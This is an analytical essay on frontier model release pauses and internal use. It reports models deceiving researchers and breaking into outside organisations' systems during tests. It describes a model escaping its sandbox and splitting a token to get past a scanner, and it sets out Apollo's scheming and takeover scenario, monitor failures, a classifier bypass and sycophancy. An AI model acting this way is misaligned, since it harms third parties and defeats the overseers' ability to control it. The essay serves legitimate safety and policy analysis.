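Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had made widely available, was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal and that GPT-5.5 had caused no disaster. Epoch AI found that the models seemed equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners had a much stronger one. Several of the older tests were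 also too easy to distinguish the two models.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering the public catalogue was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a great deal of money, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them for as long. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, though recognising a flaw is much easier if someone has already picked out the right piece of code. The curl maintainers had already used other AI scanners, which may explain why Mythos Preview found so little in curl.

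Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Schneier was therefore partly right, but his objection is about finding flaws, which matters less in deciding whether to withhold the model. If Mythos Preview had only found flaws, maintainers would have gained the most from it. Its ability to turn flaws into working attacks was the better reason for restricting it, and the evidence for that ability was strong.

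### Claude Fable 5 and its withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 had more and went to everyone. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked what users asked Fable 5 to do and blocked anything that looked like dangerous hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

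A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, so they may have finished the work. But the short gap makes it hard for outsiders to see what evidence changed the company's mind.

Some users thought Fable 5 was too restricted. Fortune (2026) reported a sharp reaction from AI researchers, including safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work.

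On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order covered foreign nationals even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

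Anthropic's tests suggested that the order had prevented little. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. The order also didn't fit the problem well, because a trick that gets around a model's safeguards works just as well for an American user.

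The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The shutdown was quick, but it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. The government approved its return to some US organisations on 26 June, and partners abroad waited longer.

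The trouble arose partly because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government or company should act. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale. It would measure how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could discover it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things.

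Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetting security professionals and was offering three levels of access. An emergency restriction on one model had become a more permanent way of deciding who could use dangerous abilities.

### What if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April?

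An unrestricted release would have given attackers a tool for writing exploits, without strong safeguards, several months before anything similar was available. Epoch AI thought that if such abilities were widely available, organisations would probably have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The maintainers' record in 2026 suggests that many could not have done so. The release would therefore probably have led to more break-ins, though nobody can say how many or how serious.

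The restriction could not have kept such abilities scarce for long. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On 3 September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was at least comparable at writing exploits. This suggests that defenders had roughly five months before such a model was released, although OpenAI added safeguards, so it wasn't the unprotected release that Anthropic feared.

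They might have used that time better. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that someone had patched before the company reported them. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. If other people can find the same flaws independently, attackers can too, so each week a report waits to be checked shortens the head start.

In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cuts the period before it discloses a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change starts in 2027 and attributes it partly to the greater chance that someone else will find the same flaw. The shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers, but keeping a flaw quiet now protects people for less time than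 it used to.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, launched in September. The new model was supposed to be especially good at working without human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

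In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow instructions properly, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). These faults made independent work a particular problem. A chatbot that misleads its user can give a bad answer, but an agent that does so while using someone's email and files may do things the user never asked for and then hide them.

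OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it to the public, but released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, in November. In the meantime, customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's new frontier model for the hardest projects. OpenAI had also paused some of its training that summer, restarting its largest run on 28 August, but cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra affected only what it sold.

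It is less clear what OpenAI did to fix the faults. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its account of the model's tests and safeguards. The card has separate sections on deception, internal deployment and safeguards, so the company was at least examining the right subjects. But the release shows only that OpenAI judged the new model good enough. The company might have retrained the model to behave better or relied on stronger safeguards around it. The best way to tell would be to compare the results of the same tests on both versions.

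OpenAI was also changing GPT-6.2 shortly before launch. Early testers complained that it got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing a task and gave confusing answers. OpenAI said that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such changes are normal in software, but they matter for a safety check because tests of an earlier version are only indirect evidence about the released one.

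If OpenAI had released the model in October, customers would probably have had a series of smaller incidents, such as agents using accounts without permission or falsely reporting that they had finished a job. A catastrophe seems less likely, because OpenAI described the model as falling slightly short of its standard, but the company may have had reasons to play down the problem. Of the three cases, this one perhaps gives the most support to a release pause. OpenAI found the fault by testing, acted before the public had access, and still had a replacement on sale within two months.

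### Did holding models back prevent harm?

The three cases show that a company can delay a release and stay in business. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so and are still among the leading developers, though in 2026 both had other models to sell during their delays. A startup with only one product would find a delay much harder.

Delay also gained some time. Students matched GPT-2's size about six months after OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI had a public model in the same class as Mythos Preview after about five months. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a company acting alone can expect an advantage of months, not years. Whether that is enough time depends on how people use it. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws, while many open-source projects hardly got started.

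It is much harder to show that the delays prevented harm, because nobody can observe the attacks that would otherwise have happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a dangerous model immediately carries a 10% chance of disaster and that a delay cuts this to 1%. The chance of three delayed releases passing without a disaster would be about 97% if delays work this well, and about 73% if they make no difference. Three releases without a disaster would therefore favour the view that delays work by only about 1.3 to 1, even though the delays in this example reduce the risk tenfold.

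Glasswing is also difficult to interpret because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, gave it to defenders and paid for them to use it at the same time. The repairs at Mozilla are evidence that giving defenders the model and paying for its use helped. Anthropic could have done both while selling the model to everyone, so the repairs do not show what the restriction achieved.

About 150 organisations joined Glasswing roughly two months after the first 50. A better test might compare how often attackers broke into each group's software over the following year. If the early partners suffered fewer successful attacks than similar organisations that joined later, the head start probably helped. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose its partners and the first group included some of the best security teams in the world. It would also need data on attacks and repairs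 that many companies prefer to keep private.

The sample is also skewed towards cases that companies announced or journalists discovered. There is no public record of the success when a company quietly drops a dangerous model, and there may be none of the failure when it quietly uses one internally. The cases of GPT-2, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra therefore provide more evidence about how a delay affects the public than about what the model does inside the company in the meantime.

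## Does keeping a model inside the company protect people outside it?

A release pause keeps a model away from nearly everyone who might misuse it. It also keeps a faulty model from reaching millions of people at once. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one out of every 10,000 conversations about medicines. If ten million members of the public each had one such conversation a day, about 1,000 of them would get dangerous advice daily. With only 5,000 employees using the model at the same rate, someone would get dangerous advice about once every two days.

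Withholding a model protects much less against theft, misuse by employees, and loss of control during training or internal use. Any of these can harm people who have never used the model, just as pathogens that escaped from laboratories harmed people who never worked in them.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

A company that offers a model through an API keeps the weights on its own servers, so delaying the release does little to prevent theft of the weights. It may make theft more tempting, because nobody can buy access to the same abilities during the pause. A delay does stop competitors from training their own models on the withheld model's outputs, but a thief with the weights would have the model itself and could remove its refusals.

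Stix and colleagues note that hostile states, employees or AI agents could steal a model. By early 2025, 20 companies had signed a set of voluntary commitments that included investing in protection for unreleased weights. Outsiders can't tell from a promise to invest how hard the weights would be to steal.

Insiders can also misuse a model without stealing it. An employee who can rewrite the model's standing instructions could tell it to always favour their own interests. As a loosely related example, Stix and colleagues cite Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. For a time, its instructions were to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok was a public product, so outsiders had some chance of noticing. Employees may also train their own variants of an internal model. The company can find these hard to track, and colleagues may reuse a faulty one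 without checking it.

A company can limit these risks by giving only a few teams or leaders access to the model. Fewer people could then misuse or leak it, but fewer would notice if one of them did. A release pause lets the company decide who gets access.

### Apollo's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which internal use could end in disaster. The first begins when a company uses its best unreleased model to automate its own AI research:

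1. The company gives the model the broad task of improving AI research. The model does well, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and more autonomy.
2. The model runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective.
3. It concludes that it could do the task better with more resources, less oversight and nobody altering its goal.
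4. It sometimes gets around a rule and gets better results. Training rewards the results, which makes the behaviour more likely.
5. The model starts to scheme, which means pursuing goals its developers did not intend while hiding this from them. It might conceal copies of itself, weaken the monitoring software or sabotage safety research.
6. It gains influence over computing resources, other agents and its own successors. By the time anyone notices, there may be millions of copies in use, and people may be unable to regain control.

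Faster research would leave staff less time to catch any of this before they use one model to build the next. In the study's example, developers today need a third as much computation each year to reach the same performance, and an internal model raises that annual gain from threefold to ninefold. Two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, so a year's ordinary progress would take six months. The study calls this tripling the rate of progress, but tripling the annual gain only doubles the speed. If the model tripled the speed, a year's progress would take four months.

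In the second scenario, people misuse a model they still control. A company makes very rapid progress through better software, so there are no new data centres for outsiders to notice. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the resulting model. They may intend to abuse it from the start, or drift into doing so. The model can plan, persuade and hack for them, which once required many people, any of whom might have refused or left a record. In the extreme case, the group takes over automated military systems and stages a coup. In a milder version, governments come to depend on the company's AI, and political power moves to the company without anyone planning it.

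A release pause prevents neither scenario, and it makes the second easier to conceal. Outsiders can test a public model themselves, but they learn about an internal one only if the company tells them or somebody leaks the information.

Both scenarios are speculative, and each step depends on the ones before it. In the first, the least certain step is probably the one from 4 to 5, since a model that breaks rules to finish a task won't necessarily develop lasting aims of its own. The second requires people willing to seize power and a model far better than any their opponents could use. But the first step is no longer hypothetical. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". They also report that Altman's goals for OpenAI were an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. A ban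 on using withheld models for AI research would address this scenario more directly than a ban on releasing them.

### How internal use differs from public use

Kwon and Casper were mainly looking for gaps in the law, but their comparison of internal and public use applies equally to a voluntary pause. They first point out that a company may remove some safeguards from an internal model and let it read private code, write experimental code and start training runs. A customer's chatbot normally can't change the company's systems.

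Employees also have more control over the model than customers, who usually go through an interface that limits and records their requests. Employees may be able to connect the model to other AI systems, with one model deciding which others to use. The combined system may do things that none of the models did when testers examined each one alone.

The biggest difference between a public model and an internal one is outside scrutiny. Users complain about a public model, researchers probe it, journalists report on it and competitors compare it with their own. None of this happens with an internal model. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of scrutiny with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

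Internal models may also change more often than released ones. Customers want stable versions, so testers have a fixed model to examine. A company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to new tools, so the model may have changed considerably a month after a safety test.

Kwon and Casper perhaps go too far in saying that internal use generates no signals for outsiders, because a victim may notice an attack, though only after the harm is done. Internal use also has one safety advantage, because the company knows who its users are and can record everything they do. The events of 2026 suggest that companies did not always use this advantage well.

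### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted that their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during training or testing.

| Developer and victim | When it happened | Known consequences | When the developer told the victim | Was the model unreleased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 server processes and copied four private code repositories | 20 July | Mainly, yes |
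| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | An agent read non-public data and wrote a test file | 10 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic: third parties | January | A model broke into their systems | August or later | Yes, an early version of Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic: a company | April or later | Opus 4.7 downloaded user data and deleted records | 27 July or later | Unclear |
| Anthropic: a security company | April or later | Mythos 5 stole credentials and used them to enter a database | 27 July or later | Unclear |
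| Anthropic: another company | April or later | A research model broke into an online application | 27 July or later | Yes |
| Meta: a company | Not published | Muse Spark 1.1 changed internal systems | Not published | Unclear |

#### Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Incident Technical Report* says that agents in training set up their improvised message board in May. By 26 May some had used the same internal service to reach the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test that was misusing the service, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way out.

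The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet and six days after the break-in ended. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own and announced it, without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents also used four accounts on other services, two of them only to read information. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public the next day.

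OpenAI's first announcement referred to a "pre-release model", which suggested that the company meant to sell it. A week later, OpenAI (2026) clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Mills is mostly right to attribute the break-in to unreleased models, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released, also took part. The prototype carried out most of the break-in, and a release pause could not have helped because OpenAI already planned to keep that model inside the company permanently.

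#### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics agency. It then broke into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

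OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and test runs. It emailed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, at least 29 days later. The size of the review helps explain the first delay but not the second. The government was also at fault for some of the delay. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reported that the prime minister was angry at the company. The government set up a taskforce and is planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

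Information Age describes the agent as internal and without the usual safeguards of public models. It could have been an unreleased model or a modified version of one already on sale. The case is worrying either way because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. A company that tightens security only around its hacking tests would not prevent a similar case.

#### Anthropic's four incidents

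Anthropic started looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations, four of them involving the same target. In each test, Claude was told to break into a fictional company and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular.

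In one incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had contacted two of the victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

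Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. Muncaster (2026) reported it on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Anthropic took at least six months to find the incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would produce about four more attacks. The risk in future tests could be much higher or lower, because these six runs shared the same kind of faulty setup. Still, the figure shows that a company can run an unreleased model often enough for rare behaviour to matter.

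Two of the four models were unreleased versions. The other two were probably also unreleased when tested, since Anthropic regularly runs these tests before release, but it has not published the dates needed to confirm this.

#### Meta

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann had already reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 entered a company's systems and changed them. Meta blamed a faulty setup by Irregular, the contractor also involved in Anthropic's tests, so problems at one supplier's test sites affected two developers. Shepparton News noted that Meta had been promoting Muse Spark 1.1 as its most capable model for practical programming. Without the date of the test, outsiders can't tell whether the promotion or the break-in came first.

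In a US Senate letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for binding federal standards on how companies test frontier models, how they contain them during tests, and when they must disclose an incident.

### Were the models or the test sites at fault?

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that its agent had gone rogue. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated. This seems a fair account of its aim, since the agents were looking for answers to their test. But Hugging Face would have had the same servers to clean up whatever the agents were trying to do.

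Anthropic at first described its own incidents in July as closer to operational failures than to model failures. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and its written reasoning often repeated this. Anthropic withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model more readily admitted that it might cause harm, but it generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing and that they pursued their tasks recklessly.

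The research model that stopped its own attack usually continued when the researchers reran the incident from various points, which makes its original decision to stop less reassuring. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Newer models therefore appear to behave better, though simulated tests may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

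These findings give only limited support to Apollo's first scenario. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise or hiding what they had done. OpenAI's agents came somewhat closer to the scenario when they created a lasting account for themselves on an internal service and shared stolen credentials with one another. The prototype that escaped in July had been in training while the earlier route to the internet was open, and it may have learned then that getting around restrictions is rewarded, which is roughly the scenario's fourth step. But it used what it gained to cheat on a test, and there is no evidence that it was trying to keep power for later.

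In these tests, the models ran without some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI's technical report says the protections around its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. In this respect, internal testing put outsiders at more risk than public use did.

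Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The spokesperson also pointed to a recent model whose training the company had delayed to improve security. Anthropic earns money by selling access to its models, so it has a reason to oppose a rule against release, but its own four incidents support the spokesperson's claim about internal models.

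### Can companies build better containment?

Defenders of a release pause can reply that these were mistakes companies can correct. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if its contractor's test sites had been cut off from the internet as intended. The known damage was also modest, and companies have a strong incentive to avoid repeating these mistakes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI imposed stricter controls even though they slowed its research. It then promised in its technical report to tighten network access, regularly run automated attacks on its own defences, monitor models' written reasoning more and set up a central team to respond to incidents.

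In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

Removing live internet access closes the simplest way out, but the restriction is only as good as the barriers that enforce it. It might have prevented the Medicare break-in, if that happened during training. It would not have been enough at Hugging Face, because that test was already supposed to have no direct internet access and the agents got out through a service meant for installing software.

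Continual testing addresses this problem by using a strong model to look for gaps, which it may find before the model in training does. The testing model has to be about as good at finding gaps as the model it is helping to contain, which is difficult when the model in training is the company's most capable. It also has to report what it finds, and someone has to act on the report. In June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue.

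The 35-second limit would greatly reduce the damage done after someone gives the order to stop. If Hugging Face's 17,000 events were spread evenly over 48 hours, about six happened each minute, so the agents could have taken only three or four more actions before stopping. Anthropic's incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and an order in the first hour would have prevented most of it. But OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents had reached the internet in July, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay.

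Companies therefore need to detect problems much sooner, but their monitoring software, though improving, is unreliable. Anthropic reports that its new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents. Another new set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's conclusion that the situation was a simulation.

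Better containment during training also offers less protection once employees are using a model. A model in training can often work with saved copies of web pages and software, but one that helps staff with their jobs needs current information and access to company systems. OpenAI gives the models its staff use both. A company could fully isolate a withheld model throughout a release pause, but the model would then be of little use for the everyday work that makes it worth keeping.

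## How much does safety depend on learning from public use?

Supporters of a release pause want testing to come before public use. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that public use is a kind of testing, and that a company that doesn't release its models will understand them less well. If so, a release pause could make the eventual release more dangerous.

### OpenAI's argument

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI explained why it planned to deploy a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from running them in the real world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than people. OpenAI thought this real-world experience was necessary because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also argued that gradual change would give people and governments time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and write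 regulations. It thought it was better for companies and governments to make mistakes with weak systems, while "the stakes are relatively low", than to have only one chance to get a powerful system right.

All of this assumes fairly steady progress. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, a developer could do little except practice by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

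Altman told an audience in India in February 2026 that iterative deployment was "working surprisingly well so far", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). In November, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, he called such incidents lessons and said contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). The incidents are an odd illustration of iterative deployment, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and learned from contact with reality without releasing anything.

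OpenAI has left open the possibility of withholding a model. In 2023 it said that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because deployment was empowering malicious actors. In 2025 it listed some alternatives for models whose risks became unacceptable, including testing them in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, and releasing only tools that the AI had developed, which amounts to permanent internal use of the model. At the same event in November, Altman said that "more caution, not less caution" was warranted, according to *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026). OpenAI and the supporters of a release pause therefore disagree more about when a company should withhold a model than about whether it ever should.

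### What Microsoft learned from Bing

Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot before launch, using what Microsoft (2023) called state-of-the-art methods for finding and reducing harms. In February 2023 it opened a limited preview to selected people in more than 169 countries (Microsoft, *The new Bing & Edge*). Within a week, it had found that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days*. A New York Times reporter's conversation with the chatbot, also known as Sydney, had lasted two hours.

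Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Few people lost much, because only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The company soon raised the session limit to six exchanges, added a counter and let users choose between more precise and more creative replies. In a May announcement, it wrote that learning from the preview had been "critical to our success".

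This is only moderate evidence that Microsoft needed to release the chatbot. Rempel Garner and Marcus pointed out that similar incidents had occurred months before the launch. From the preview, Microsoft seems mainly to have learned that the incidents happened because long chats confused the model, and how many people had long chats. It could have discovered the cause by paying testers to talk to the chatbot for two hours. Microsoft did benefit from outside scrutiny, since journalists and users made the problem hard to ignore.

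Users' ratings were much less informative. That same week, 71% of the ratings on Bing's AI answers were "thumbs up". Corrections after release can also hurt people who rely on a product. Rempel Garner and Marcus noted that Replika, another chatbot company, changed its policies after the Sydney affair in ways that caused some users acute emotional distress.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Two years later, favourable ratings helped cause a failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

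OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

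The update had passed its automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the update with those of other users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed these doubts and launched the update.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy, agreed to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the numbers looked good, and planned an opt-in trial phase for some users.

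The case partly supports iterative deployment, because OpenAI had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and its staff could hardly have discovered this by using the model at work. But OpenAI also had a warning before launch and overruled it. Moreover, public use teaches developers little unless they are looking for the right thing. OpenAI missed the fault in a small public trial because it was measuring whether people liked the model, and they did.

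OpenAI could probably also have found the problem through a much smaller release, if it had asked users better questions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a release to 1% of them would have reached about five million people.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's best-documented recent example of learning from use came from monitored use by a limited number of staff rather than by the public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly the same distance apart.

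Earlier models had generally given up when they ran into the restrictions of a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had it compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significantly better training method. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then submitted its work publicly on GitHub.

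OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The damage was trivial, and the method may even have helped the contestants, but OpenAI could not retract it.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Software that checked one action at a time could have allowed each step.

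OpenAI paused staff access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. A new monitor reviewed the model's whole sequence of actions and could pause a session until the user had checked it. OpenAI also made it easier for staff to see what the model had done.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too low in at least one case, where the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

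The break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month happened during hacking tests rather than ordinary staff work, so it does not contradict the account. But it suggests that OpenAI applied the lessons too narrowly. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, which requires computing power estimated at 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models.

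### Did OpenAI need use, or public use?

OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. The experience does support deploying a model in steps, but every step took place inside the company, so a release pause would have allowed them all.

The evidence that OpenAI needed any real use to find these problems is also weaker than its summary suggests. The contest entry came from an internal evaluation, and the attempt to retrieve private solutions also involved an evaluation system. Tests that gave the model enough time and a realistic task might have revealed both. OpenAI's older tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, so the main lesson may be that tests should resemble the work models will do. However, companies often learn what that work involves only by letting people use the model for it, and staff use is an easy way to find out.

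Staff use is unlikely to reveal how a model affects a lonely teenager or what thousands of fraudsters would try, and it produces fewer conversations than public use. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a developer needs about three times as many conversations as the average number between failures. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, that is 30,000. A group that has 50,000 conversations a day would probably see it on the first day. If the failure happens once in a million conversations, the group would need about 60 days for the same chance. These estimates assume that the group's conversations resemble the public's and that somebody recognises the failure.

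Public use is hard to replace for finding failures that are very rare or that depend on who the users are. Use by staff can reveal failures that depend mainly on the model's own persistence or skill, as in this case.

### Do institutions adapt?

Organisations that AI affects directly have sometimes reacted quickly. Rempel Garner and Marcus observed that several large Wall Street banks had banned internal use of ChatGPT by February 2023, three months after its launch. Banks could not have written sensible rules about chatbots before seeing one. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* makes the same argument about political problems such as unemployment and misinformation, which people can prepare for better when change is gradual and they have actual AI systems to think about.

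Legislatures and whole industries have been much slower. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, Congress had still not passed a law dealing with AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). When GPT-4 came out in 2023, Altman expected it to disrupt the software industry quickly. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra, in an interview that 凤凰网 published in Chinese, that he had underestimated how long people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same way. He was rather glad of this inertia because it made the transition smoother.

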